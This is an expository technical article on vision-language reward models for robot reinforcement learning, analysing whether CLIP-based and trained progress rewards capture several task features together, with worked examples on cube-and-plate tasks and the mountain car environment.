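# Whether vision-language rewards capture several task features at once

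## How a model turns a sentence and an image into a reward

A vision-language reward is a score that a model computes from camera images and a goal stated in words, such as "put the red cube on the blue plate". Robots and simulated agents learn from this score by trial and error, and behaviour that raises it becomes more frequent. Early versions date from about 2022. By late 2026, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) listed 114 methods.

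In the example goal, the cube has to be the red one, the plate has to be the blue one, and the cube has to end up on top of the plate. Each condition or quantity that success depends on is a task feature. A score can rise while one of the features is wrong, so anyone who uses it to train a robot needs to know which features affect it.

### Reinforcement learning and its reward

In reinforcement learning an agent acts step by step. At each step it receives an observation (here, a camera image) and takes an action, and the rule that maps observations to actions is its policy. After the action comes a number, the reward. The training algorithm changes the policy so as to increase the expected sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less:

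$$G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

The reward at step *t* is $r_t$, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at step 10 adds about 0.35 to the sum. The task affects training only through the reward. If the reward does not depend on the colour of the plate, training does not push the policy towards finding the right plate.

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) points out that many of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning came where a reward was readily available, such as a win or a loss, a change in the game score, or forward motion. Household tasks have no such ready-made reward, so an engineer who wants a robot arm to put a bowl on a plate typically writes a formula for the distance to the target and adds a test that the bowl rests on the plate with the gripper open. The next task needs a new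 formula. Some goals are hard to define in code at all. Baumli and colleagues mention building a house, which is hard to define even in a simulator where a program can read every state variable. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of folding cloth, where the code would have to track many separate points on the fabric, and different points for different folds.

The simulator's variables are also unavailable on real robots. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) report in *RoboReward* that researchers working with real robots have mostly relied on people to label each attempt, or on hand-designed reward functions that take a long time to tune and break easily. Language models can write reward code from a description, but Wang and colleagues observe that such methods usually assume access to the environment's code and exact state. A reward computed from an image and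 a sentence needs neither, and researchers can change the task by changing the sentence.

### CLIP and cosine similarity

The simplest vision-language reward uses CLIP, a vision-language model (VLM) that OpenAI released in 2021. A VLM takes both images and text as input. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. Both encoders place their embeddings in the same space, so an image can be compared directly with a sentence.

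Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. A batch of *N* pairs gives *N*² possible pairings of an image with a text, of which *N* are correct. Training raises the similarity of the correct pairings and lowers that of the incorrect ones, which number slightly over a billion at the batch size they used, 32,768. They first tried to predict each caption word by word, but this was slow, so they switched to the easier problem of predicting which whole text belongs with which image. A detail in a caption therefore affects training only to the extent that it helps distinguish that caption from the others in the batch.

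The similarity in question is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. One multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the two lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, take this number directly as the reward, where **g** is the embedding of the goal sentence and **x** that of the current image:

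$$R = \frac{\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{x}}{\lVert \mathbf{g} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three made-up ones to show the arithmetic. The goal "a red cube on a blue plate" has the embedding (2, 1, 2), whose length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Three images, whose embeddings also have length 3, score as follows.

| Image | Embedding | Product with the goal | Reward |
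|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes and plates apart | (2, −2, 1) | 4 − 2 + 2 = 4 | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 |
| Red cube on blue plate | (1, 2, 2) | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| Blue cube on red plate | (2, 2, 1) | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |

The reward doubles when a cube reaches a plate, but it is the same for the right arrangement and the wrong one. The embeddings of those two images differ by (1, 0, −1), which is perpendicular to the goal vector, so the difference does not affect the cosine. The reward can therefore leave out information that the embedding contains.

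To train a policy, Rocamonde and colleagues use this score in place of the simulator's reward. They store the images the agent sees, pass them through the image encoder in batches, and compare the resulting embeddings with the goal embedding, which they compute only once. CLIP does not change during training. The goals are single sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

They also offer a refinement called goal-baseline regularization. Besides the goal, the user writes a sentence for the neutral state of the scene, for instance "a humanoid robot". A line runs through the two text embeddings, and the method shifts the image embedding toward that line before comparing it with the goal:

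$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \alpha \, \mathrm{proj}_L \mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \rVert^2$$

Here **s** is the image embedding and **g** the goal embedding, both scaled to length 1, and $\mathrm{proj}_L \mathbf{s}$ is the point on the line nearest to **s**. The formula reduces to the plain cosine at α = 0, and at α = 1 it discards everything in the image embedding that is perpendicular to the direction from baseline to goal. This is meant to remove information irrelevant to the task, but it may also remove task features that lie outside that direction. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave α as a setting to tune.

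Baumli and colleagues turn the same inputs into a yes-or-no reward. They compare the image with the goal sentence and a set of alternative sentences, convert the similarities into probabilities, and give a reward of 1 if the goal's probability exceeds a threshold. Converting similarities into probabilities magnifies small differences. Suppose the image has a similarity of 0.30 to the goal and 0.25 to a single alternative. Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 and exponentiating gives the goal a probability of about 0.993. The reward also depends heavily on the alternatives. If none of them mentions a red plate, the comparison doesn't penalise an image that shows one.

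Opinions on the CLIP reward differ. *Preference VLM* (2025) plots the cosine reward over an expert's recorded attempt at a task. The reward tracks only part of the expert's progress, and the paper judges it too coarse for fine manipulation. Wang and colleagues call such rewards noisy. Rocamonde and colleagues are more hopeful, because they attribute the failures they saw to known limits of the VLMs of the time, such as weak spatial reasoning, and expect better models to remove most of them.

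### Models trained on robot video

Another way to get a reward is to train a VLM to produce one. A progress reward model estimates how far an attempt has advanced toward the stated goal. Researchers usually build one by fine-tuning a general VLM on recordings of robots at work.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model from Qwen3-VL-4B, an openly available VLM, on over a million executions from 21 kinds of robot, including human videos, simulations and failed attempts. For each frame, the model predicts the progress so far, between 0 and 1, and whether the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one fulfils the instruction better. The estimate for a frame depends only on that frame and earlier ones, so it can serve as a reward while the robot is still moving.

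Robometer computes its progress score by assigning probabilities to ten intervals between 0 and 1, then averaging the intervals' midpoints, weighted by those probabilities. Different predictions can therefore give the same score. Equal probability on the intervals around 0.25 and 0.75 gives 0.5, as does equal probability on those around 0.45 and 0.55, although the model is far less certain about progress in the first case.

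Lee and colleagues' model, RoboReward, grades a whole execution once, at its end, on a scale from 1 to 5. In an experiment on three simulated manipulation tasks, they trained a VLM to predict a plain success label, a continuous progress score or a five-level progress score, and then trained policies on each. Both progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, while the learned success label did clearly worse. They chose the five-level score over the continuous one because people can assign it more consistently. The features such models learn to detect depend on how developers label the training videos.

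### General models under a prompt

With a suitable prompt, a large general-purpose VLM can also supply the reward without any robot training. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, give such a model 30 frames from a video and a description of the task, and ask for the percentage of completion in each frame. When they supplied the frames in order, the model tended to return steadily rising numbers whatever the robot was doing. They therefore shuffle the frames and mark only the first as the starting point, because many videos would look just as plausible backwards. After shuffling, the model can't infer progress from a frame's position in the sequence and has to rely on what the frame shows.

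Wang and colleagues ask for a comparison instead, because they found raw scores from a VLM noisy and inconsistent. Their method, RL-VLM-F, takes two images from the agent's recent experience. A first prompt has the VLM describe how well each image meets the goal, and a second extracts a verdict: the first image, the second, or no discernible difference. The method throws away pairs with no difference and trains a separate reward function *r* on the rest. It fits *r* so that the probability of preferring image 1 to image 0 is

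$$P(1 \succ 0) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}}$$

If two images have rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, the first is preferred with a probability of about 0.73. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves this probability unchanged, so the comparisons determine only the differences between rewards and don't show whether the task is finished. The policy learns from *r* rather than directly from the VLM, so a task feature can be lost either in the VLM's judgments or in the function fitted to them.

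### The kinds in use in 2026

In their survey, Liang and colleagues sort the 114 methods into five families by the question each method's output is meant to answer, because how a model was built does not determine what its output means.

| Family | Question | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | 12 | RoboReward's grade at the end of an execution |
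| Absolute Progress | How far along is it? | 29 | The CLIP reward of Rocamonde and colleagues; the percentages of Ma and colleagues |
| Relative | Which is better? | 23 | RL-VLM-F |
| Temporal Value | Which stage is this, and what can still be achieved? | 26 | RynnValue, which predicts the seconds left until completion |
| Hybrid | Several of these at once | 24 | Robometer |

RoboReward's grade nominally measures progress, but it counts as an outcome measure because it is given only once, after the execution has ended. CLIP's cosine similarity is classified under progress, although nobody trained it to measure progress. Temporal Value can differ between two robots in the same position, because a slower robot needs more time to finish and a less skilled policy has a lower expected return.

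The same survey tests 27 current evaluators on a new benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K. Nineteen are specialised models or methods for robotics, including Robometer and RoboReward. Seven are general-purpose VLMs, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the testers prompted with a pair of frames or a whole sequence. The last is a general decision model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. None of the 27 is a plain CLIP similarity. CLIP is still the easiest design to analyse because its reward is one line of arithmetic on two vectors, but results about it do not necessarily apply to the newer models.

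All these designs compress a scene, or a whole video, into one number or a handful. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, note that the meaning of the number depends on its calibration and on the quantity it is meant to approximate. A progress value of 0.6 might mean that a red cube is halfway to the blue plate, or that a blue cube is already on it. A preference shows which of two images ranked higher, but not whether colour, position or lighting determined the ranking. Extra outputs help only if they respond to different things. Robometer's progress, success and preference outputs could all favour the wrong cube. Reinforcement learning then favours whatever behaviour raises the number, so the policy can get a feature wrong without losing reward if the number does not depend on that feature.

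## What has to be shown before saying that a reward captures several features

Someone who says that a reward captures the colour of a cube may mean any of five things:

- A classifier can recover the colour from the model's internal representation.
- The score changes when the colour changes.
- The score moves in the right direction when only the colour changes.
- The score depends on the colour of the right object, and not just on whether that colour appears somewhere in the image.
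- The score still requires the right colour after training has pushed a policy toward whatever scores highest.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

### The evidence for each claim

To test whether a representation contains a feature, researchers usually freeze the encoder and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the embedding. They then test the probe on combinations of features absent from its training data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, show that a probe's loss can overstate how much information is missing but, on average, cannot understate it, so a failed probe may only mean that the probe was too weak. They also warn that a successful probe may find information that the model never uses to produce its output. CLIP is an example. Koishigarina, Uselis and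 Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but not Uni-Modally*, could read from its image embeddings which colour belonged to which object, but using its similarity score to choose between correct and swapped captions gave close to chance accuracy.

Showing that a feature changes the score requires an intervention. In a simulator, one can recolour the cube, render the scene again and compare the two scores. The difference should then be compared with how much the score varies for irrelevant reasons. If moving a lamp changes the score by 0.10, a difference of 0.05 between red and blue will not guide a policy reliably.

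To show the direction of the effect, the two scenes have to match in everything else, including the plate, the arm's pose and the camera, because any other difference may produce the change. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studies this problem in rewards learned from preferences, where a distractor feature can correlate with the true reward without causing it. The comparison also has to be repeated in different settings, since red might raise the score on one plate and lower it on the other.

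Binding means attaching a property or relation to the right object. Huang and colleagues use two lists to describe a scene, one of the features present anywhere in it and one of its objects, each recorded as a combination of features. Suppose a scene has a red cube on the left plate and a blue cube on the right plate, and the cubes are then swapped. The feature list stays the same, because both scenes contain red, blue, two cubes and two occupied plates, but the object list changes. If the goal is a red cube on the left plate, the score has to be higher before the swap than after it.

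No fixed set of test images can establish the claim about optimisation, because a policy in training reaches scenes that the test set does not contain. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification* reports that distractor features greatly widen the gap between the behaviour used to learn the reward and the behaviour that reinforcement learning then produces. The evidence has to come from a policy trained against the score, with each condition checked separately using the simulator's state or human labels. An overall success rate is not enough. Liang and colleagues note that, in a test called CriticHack, optimising against a frozen reward can raise task success and also raise wrong-object failures, in which the policy performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name.

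Some of these claims imply others. If a reward depends only on the embedding and a fixed sentence, and the score changes when a feature changes, then the embedding must have changed too, so it carries at least some information about the feature. But an embedding can carry information about a feature without the score changing, as CLIP's pairings show.

### A two-by-two test

Take the instruction "put the red cube on the left plate". Each test scene has two plates and a single cube, red or blue, resting on one of them. That gives four possible endings. The scores below are invented. The first reward gives most of its credit for the cube:

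| Additive reward | Right-hand plate (wrong) | Left plate (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue cube (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Red cube (correct) | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The other gives almost nothing until both conditions hold:

| Conjunctive reward | Right-hand plate (wrong) | Left plate (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue cube (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Red cube (correct) | 0.22 | 0.90 |

Both rewards rank full success first. Both also pass the test of direction, since correcting either condition raises the score whatever the state of the other. They differ in the interaction, which measures how much more a correct plate is worth when the cube is also correct:

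$$I = R_{\text{both}} - R_{\text{cube only}} - R_{\text{plate only}} + R_{\text{neither}}$$

For the additive reward this is 0.65 − 0.60 − 0.25 + 0.20 = 0. For the conjunctive reward it is 0.90 − 0.22 − 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.66. Let *c* be 1 for a red cube and 0 for a blue one, and let *p* be 1 for the left plate and 0 for the other. The two rewards are then

$$R_{\text{add}} = 0.20 + 0.40c + 0.05p$$

$$R_{\text{conj}} = 0.20 + 0.02c + 0.02p + 0.66cp$$

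Only the conjunctive formula has a term that depends on both conditions at once. *VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) uses the same distinction to interpret value functions in a simulated taxi game. Its linear model has one weight per feature, and the largest weight was for having the passenger in the taxi. Its quadratic model adds a weight for every pair of features, such as the taxi's column and the passenger's destination.

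The difference matters when a policy is trained on the score. Suppose the robot always reaches the right-hand plate, which is close but wrong, while an attempt at the correct left-hand plate succeeds with probability *q* and scores 0.20 if it fails. Under the additive reward, taking the red cube to the wrong plate scores 0.60, and trying for the correct plate scores 0.20 + 0.45*q* on average. The correct plate therefore has the higher expected reward only if *q* is above 0.89. Under the conjunctive reward, the threshold is about 0.03. A robot that succeeds at the left plate half the time would learn to use the wrong plate from the additive reward and the correct one from the conjunctive reward.

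Doubling all four scores doubles the interaction, while adding a constant to them leaves it unchanged, so a comparison between models should divide the interaction by the range of the scores. That gives 0 for the additive reward and 0.66/0.70 ≈ 0.94 for the conjunctive one. If a threshold makes the reward 1 above 0.62 and 0 below, both tables become the same perfect test for success. But the additive reward scores full success only 0.05 higher than a red cube on the wrong plate, and a change of lighting could easily shift the scores by that much.

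A large interaction does not establish binding either. A score could be high whenever the image contains something red and the left plate is occupied. With one cube, this score would produce the conjunctive table. With two cubes, it would be just as high when a blue cube is on the left plate and a red one is on the right. Unlike the two-by-two test, the swap test described earlier would detect this.

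With five yes-or-no conditions, the full table has 32 endings. A smaller test compares full success with the five near misses that get exactly one condition wrong. A reward that requires every condition should give all five much lower scores than full success. In the example, the additive reward drops by 0.40 for the wrong cube but only by 0.05 for the wrong plate, while the conjunctive reward drops by 0.68 for either mistake.

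How much interaction one should want depends on the use. The conjunctive reward gives a beginner almost no guidance, because picking the correct cube earns only 0.02. Partial credit helps exploration, and it does less harm if a true success signal is also available. Kim and colleagues rely on a known theorem about this. If Φ assigns a number to every state, one can replace the reward *R* for moving from state *s* to *s′* with

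$$R' = R + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

and the best policy stays the same. An additive score could serve as Φ without redefining the task. When the vision-language score is the only reward, nothing else corrects its weighting. Choosing among finished attempts is less demanding, since, as Liang and colleagues observe, it needs only the order of the candidates. Both example rewards would pick a fully correct attempt if there were one to pick.

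### Why similarity scores tend to add

The structure of CLIP's cosine reward tends to produce the additive table. This matters in practice because researchers still propose such rewards. For example, *Reward-Zero* (2026) adds a signal based on CLIP similarity to hand-written robot rewards, partly because comparing embeddings takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, while having a model write a caption takes about 2 seconds.

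With the goal and image embeddings scaled to length 1, the cosine is simply the dot product $R = \hat{\mathbf g} \cdot \hat{\mathbf x}$. The goal stays fixed, so the reward is linear in the normalised image embedding. Now assume that this embedding is roughly a sum of a constant vector, a vector for the cube's colour and a vector for the plate:

$$\hat{\mathbf x}(c,p) \approx \mathbf m + \mathbf u_c + \mathbf v_p$$

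Taking the dot product with the goal gives

$$R(c,p) \approx \hat{\mathbf g}\cdot\mathbf m + \hat{\mathbf g}\cdot\mathbf u_c + \hat{\mathbf g}\cdot\mathbf v_p$$

This is a sum of separate credits, so its interaction is zero to the same approximation. The same is true for any goal sentence. Rewording the instruction to stress the left plate may raise the plate's credit from 0.05 to 0.20, but it cannot make that credit depend on the cube.

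Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, supply the exact version. Any four embeddings arranged in a two-by-two table split into a mean, a part for each feature and an interaction component. For the fully correct scene that component is

$$\mathbf w = \tfrac14\left(\hat{\mathbf x}_{\text{both}} - \hat{\mathbf x}_{\text{cube only}} - \hat{\mathbf x}_{\text{plate only}} + \hat{\mathbf x}_{\text{neither}}\right)$$

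The interaction component $\mathbf w$ is zero exactly when the four points form a parallelogram, as in the word-vector relation in which "woman" minus "man" equals "queen" minus "king". The interaction in the reward is $4\,\hat{\mathbf g}\cdot\mathbf w$. A similarity score can therefore produce the conjunctive table only if the image embedding has an interaction component and the goal vector points partly along it.

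The assumption that features combine additively is partly right. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) reports that CLIP embeddings of composite concepts are often close to a sum with one vector per factor. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, measured the fit on image sets with controlled features. They averaged the embeddings of all images that share a value, such as a shape or a colour, and used sums of those averages to reconstruct each image's embedding. After rescaling to keep a few dominant directions from determining the result, they found that the sums explained about 0.4 to 0.6 of the variance, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. This leaves a good deal of variance unexplained, which could include interactions between features. Their framework also leaves out which attribute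 belongs to which object, so these figures do not show whether the embeddings capture that binding.

Models whose embeddings were closer to a sum of per-feature vectors were also better at recognising features in unfamiliar combinations, so a designer may want an encoder with this structure apart from its use in rewards. Uselis and colleagues use a separate linear classifier for each feature, and a system built that way can require a positive result from every classifier. But a cosine reward uses a single dot product, so a strong match on colour can make up for a weak match on position.

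Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that an idealised CLIP cannot represent binding in scenes with two objects. The embedding of an image of a car and a ball should lie close to the embeddings of both objects and far from those of all others. If the embeddings of all objects sum to roughly zero, the best position is the normalised sum of the car's vector and the ball's. A colour shifts an object's vector slightly toward the text embedding of that colour, by the same amount for either object if neither has a typical colour. A red car with a black ball and a black car with a red ball therefore have the same sum, car plus ball plus red plus black.

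The weak step in the proof is the choice of the best position. Kang and colleagues start from the requirement that an image match the objects it shows better than those it does not, but vectors other than the sum can satisfy this. The probes of Koishigarina and colleagues could tell swapped pairings apart, so real CLIP embeddings do differ between them. The proof is therefore better evidence about what a simple additive encoder would do than about what CLIP's embeddings contain.

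It also helps to show how binding would break the additive argument. Suppose that a two-cube scene still gets the sum of its cubes' vectors, but that the encoder has a specific vector for each combination, such as "red on the left". Leaving aside the final rescaling to length 1, the score for red on the left and blue on the right, minus the score for the swapped scene, is

$$R_{\text{both}} + R_{\text{neither}} - R_{\text{plate only}} - R_{\text{cube only}}$$

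This is the interaction from the two-by-two test. The two scenes tie with the additive scores, while the correct pairing leads by 0.66 with the conjunctive scores. The two-by-two test and the swap test measure the same thing for an encoder of this kind, but other models can pass one and fail the other, as the red-somewhere example shows.

The additivity assumption applies to the embedding after normalisation. Even if the raw embedding is a perfect sum, dividing by its length creates a small interaction when that length varies between scenes. If the raw vector for the fully correct scene were 2% longer than the other three, its score in the additive table would drop from 0.65 to about 0.637, and the interaction would be −0.013. A small non-zero interaction is therefore weak evidence that the encoder represents the combination.

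The vectors in the sum also belong to the image encoder, so they cannot simply be replaced with the embeddings of the words "red" and "left". Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) explain in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* that image and text embeddings have different geometries, so text concepts cannot exactly reconstruct an image embedding. They designed their own method only to preserve the similarities between images. A list of words that approximately reconstructs an image embedding therefore does not reliably show how much credit the reward gives each feature.

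The goal-baseline variant of Rocamonde and colleagues is not linear once its setting α is above zero, but this does not help with conjunctions. At α = 1, the reward is 1 minus half the squared distance to the goal, measured along the line from baseline to goal. Suppose a scene starts 0.3 from the goal on this line and each correct condition brings it 0.1 closer. The reward is 0.955 with neither condition, 0.980 with either one and 0.995 with both. The interaction is −0.01, meaning that the second condition adds 0.01 less reward than the first.

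None of this algebra applies to a progress reward model or a prompted VLM, which can process the sentence and the image together before producing a number. Such a model could return either table, and only testing it would show which.

### What successful demonstrations leave open

Most robot recordings show successful attempts, and it is tempting to test a reward by checking that it rises during them. For the example instruction, every successful recording ends with the red cube on the left plate, which is one of the four endings in the table. Its first frame adds a scene in which neither condition holds yet. Suppose that this scene scores 0.20. The recording then reveals only the total rise:

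$$\text{rise} = \text{credit for cube} + \text{credit for plate} + \text{interaction}$$

The rise in reward is a single number, so it cannot determine the three terms that add up to it. For the additive reward, the rise is 0.40 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.45. A reward that gives 0.45 for the cube and ignores the plate rises by the same amount, as does one that gives all 0.45 for the plate. A thousand more recordings of the same kind would make the estimate of the rise more precise but would not separate its parts. The frames in between do not help much either. When the gripper holds the red cube in mid-air, the cube is the right colour and is not yet on the plate, but the arm's pose and the elapsed time have also changed.

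A common summary of such tests is value-order correlation, the correlation between a model's scores for the frames of an execution and the order in which the frames occurred. Liang and colleagues point out that any score that rises with time does well on it. A score based only on elapsed time, with no image input, would get a perfect 1. *Reward-Zero* includes a related test of whether scores increase from one stage of completion to the next, and its CLIP reward ordered 72% of the forward steps correctly. This result is useful for assessing a training signal, but if several conditions improve from stage to stage, it does not show which of them raised the score.

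A successful policy can be misleading in the same way. If the training scene contains only one cube, a robot can learn to put it on the correct plate from a reward that ignores colour, and the omission will show only when a second cube appears. Liang and colleagues add that a policy's performance depends on the learning algorithm and the control system as well as the reward.

Recordings of similar tasks can supply some of the missing endings. A video made for "put the red cube on the right plate" can serve as a wrong-plate ending when it is scored against the instruction for the left plate, provided the rest of the scene matches. The other endings have to come from staged scenes or real failures. Liang and colleagues collected such failures into contrast suites, which pair an execution that deserves credit with one that shares its usual cues but does not deserve credit.

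## Plotting the reward against a known quantity: the mountain car, the pole and the humanoid

The simplest way to test a reward, which requires no training, is to set a single quantity in a simulator, such as the angle of a pole, to a series of known values, render an image at each value and plot the score. In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues did this for two textbook control problems, trained policies on the same rewards, and then experimented with a simulated humanoid. By their account, earlier researchers had either fine-tuned CLIP for the task or had little success with goals given in words, which makes this study a natural starting point.

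### The pole and the car

In CartPole, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole balanced on top of it, and the goal sentence was "pole vertically upright on top of the cart". In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to reach a flag on the hill to its right, and the goal sentence was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag". Rocamonde and colleagues plotted the CLIP reward against the pole's angle and the car's horizontal position for several strengths α of goal-baseline regularization.

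The pole's reward was highest when the pole was upright, whatever the value of α. The standard mountain car environment draws the hill as a thin black line on a white background, and with this drawing the car's reward peaked in roughly the right place but was irregular elsewhere. When Rocamonde and colleagues rendered the car and the mountain with realistic textures and used strong regularization, the reward curve became smooth, and they describe its shape as resembling the slope of the hill.

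The training results matched the plots. Policies reached 100% success on the pole and on the textured car for most values of α, and none succeeded on the untextured car. Having the reward's maximum in the right place was therefore not enough to train a successful policy.

It is less clear how much of this success came from the CLIP reward. The standard CartPole episode ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward teaches balancing. A constant 0.2 per step, for example, adds up to 40 over 200 steps but only 2 over ten. Rocamonde and colleagues removed these early endings for that reason. According to their appendix, the agent instead receives a negative reward for dropping the pole and a positive one for reaching the flag, but their pseudocode stores only the CLIP score. If the agents received these rewards as well as the CLIP score, the 100% results don't show that the CLIP reward alone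 would have been enough. The comparison between the two cars is safer, because the same bonus would have applied to both.

The plots also don't show how large the effect is. In the published version, Rocamonde and colleagues rescale the rewards to run from 0 to 1, so a smooth curve could represent a change in the cosine of 0.2 or 0.002. A tiny change may be enough in a simulator where nothing else varies, but probably not on a real robot.

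Later plots of CLIP rewards show mixed results. *Reward-Zero* plots its score against the percentage of the task completed. It reports that the score rises steadily when the goal looks very different from the starting scene, but is noisier when the relevant objects are small or partly hidden. In *MARVL* (2026), the raw CLIP reward often falls as a correct execution nears its goal, and it jumps when the camera moves.

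### Position, height and the shape of the hill

A curve that looks like the hill invites the conclusion that the reward captures both where the car is and what the terrain is like. The plot cannot support this, because the hill never changes. In the environment's source code, Sigaud sets the height of the ground at position *x* to

$$h(x) = 0.45 \sin(3x) + 0.55$$

Height is thus a function of position, and a reward that depends only on position can have any shape, including that of the hill. The track runs from −1.2 to 0.6, with the valley floor near −0.52 and the flag at 0.45. The same code tilts the car by cos(3*x*) radians, which gives these values (a positive tilt means that the right end is higher):

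| Position | Height | Distance to flag | Tilt of car |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.20 | 0.75 | 1.65 | −51° |
| −1.00 | 0.49 | 1.45 | −57° |
| −0.52 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 1° |
| −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 57° |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 52° |
| 0.45 | 0.99 | 0 | 13° |

Between the valley floor and the flag, the car gets both higher and closer to the flag, so this half of the plot cannot separate the effects of height and closeness on the reward. The left half can, because as the car backs up the left slope, it gets higher but farther from the flag. If the reward rises there too, it does not depend on closeness to the flag alone.

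A sharper test compares two positions with nearly the same height. The height is 0.749 at −1.2 and 0.746 at 0.15, a difference of less than half a percent of the height range. A reward that depended only on height would score the two images almost equally, while a reward for closeness to the flag would score the second much higher. But the car also tilts in opposite directions in the two images, and at −1.2 part of it is outside the frame. The positions −1.0 and −0.05 also have nearly equal heights, and the whole car is visible at both. Drawing the car level in both images would remove the difference in tilt.

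Even equal scores at equal heights would not show that the terrain matters. The car's height is visible from how far up the image it appears, so a score could follow height perfectly if someone deleted the hill. To test the terrain, one has to change the ground and leave the car where it is. For instance, one could put a level car in the middle of the frame, at *x* = −0.3, and draw the ground as

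$$h_{\pm}(x) = 0.6 \pm 0.25\,\bigl(1 - \cos(3(x + 0.3))\bigr)$$

With the minus sign, the car stands on a peak, and the ground falls to about 0.12 at both edges. With the plus sign, it stands at the bottom of a valley whose sides rise to about 1.08. The car and a flag beside it can have the same pixels in both images, but only the first image matches "a car at the peak of the mountain". If the first image scores higher, scoring both again without the car would show how much of the difference comes from the background alone. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a test that changes the terrain while keeping the car fixed.

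The goal sentence has a similar ambiguity. It asks for a car at the peak and next to the flag, but in the standard environment the flag always stands near the peak. Moving the flag to the valley floor would give the four scenes needed for a two-by-two test. Rocamonde and colleagues did not need to separate the two conditions to solve the task, since a car that met one also met the other.

The distinction still matters for training. Gymnasium's official documentation, *Mountain Car Continuous*, lists a maximum engine push of 0.0015 per step, against a gravitational pull of up to 0.0025. A car that starts at rest at −0.5 and drives right at full throttle reaches only about −0.08 before it rolls back, so it must first reverse up the left slope to gather speed. A reward for closeness to the flag penalises this run-up, while a reward for height encourages it. A hill-shaped reward is therefore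 useful for this task even if the score does not depend on the terrain.

### What goal-baseline regularization removes

The smooth curve appeared only with regularization, so it matters what that step does to the score. As before, **g** and **s** are the goal and image embeddings, scaled to length 1. Let **b** be the embedding of the baseline sentence, scaled in the same way. For the car, that sentence was "a car in the mountain". The point nearest to **s** on the line through **b** and **g** is **b** + *t*(**g** − **b**), where

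$$t = \frac{(\mathbf s - \mathbf b)\cdot(\mathbf g - \mathbf b)}{\lVert \mathbf g - \mathbf b\rVert^2}$$

The coordinate *t* is 0 at the baseline sentence and 1 at the goal sentence. Let **v** be the rest of the image embedding, the part that leads from this point to **s** at a right angle to the line. Regularization multiplies **v** by 1 − α before measuring the distance to the goal, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

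$$R_\alpha = 1 - \tfrac12 (1-t)^2 \lVert \mathbf g - \mathbf b\rVert^2 - \tfrac12 (1-\alpha)^2 \lVert \mathbf v\rVert^2$$

At α = 0 the two squared terms add up to the full squared distance between **s** and **g**. For vectors of length 1, that squared distance is 2 − 2 **s**·**g**, so the reward is the plain cosine. Lundgren (2025) uses the same step in *Shaping Rewards with Temporal Information to Guide Reinforcement Learning*. At α = 1 the last term disappears, and the image affects the reward only through *t*.

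The settings in between are weighted averages of these two extremes:

$$R_\alpha = (1-\alpha)^2 R_0 + \bigl[1 - (1-\alpha)^2\bigr] R_1$$

At α = 0.5, for example, the plain cosine has a weight of one quarter and the fully regularized reward has a weight of three quarters. The plain cosine depends on the image's similarity to the goal sentence, while the regularized reward depends on that similarity minus the similarity to the baseline sentence. A second task feature therefore affects the score only if it changes the image's similarity to at least one of the two sentences, and at α = 1 it has to change the difference between the two similarities.

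An example with invented vectors shows the effect. Let **b** = (2, 1, 2)/3 and **g** = (1, 2, 2)/3. Image A has the embedding (2, 2, 1)/3 and shows a car halfway up a textured mountain. Image B has the embedding (2, 2, −1)/3 and shows the same car in the same place with the mountain deleted. Deleting the mountain lowers the similarity to both sentences from 8/9 to 4/9, because both mention it, but the coordinate *t* stays at 0.5.

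| α | Image A (mountain) | Image B (no mountain) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.889 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 0.5 | 0.951 | 0.840 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0 |

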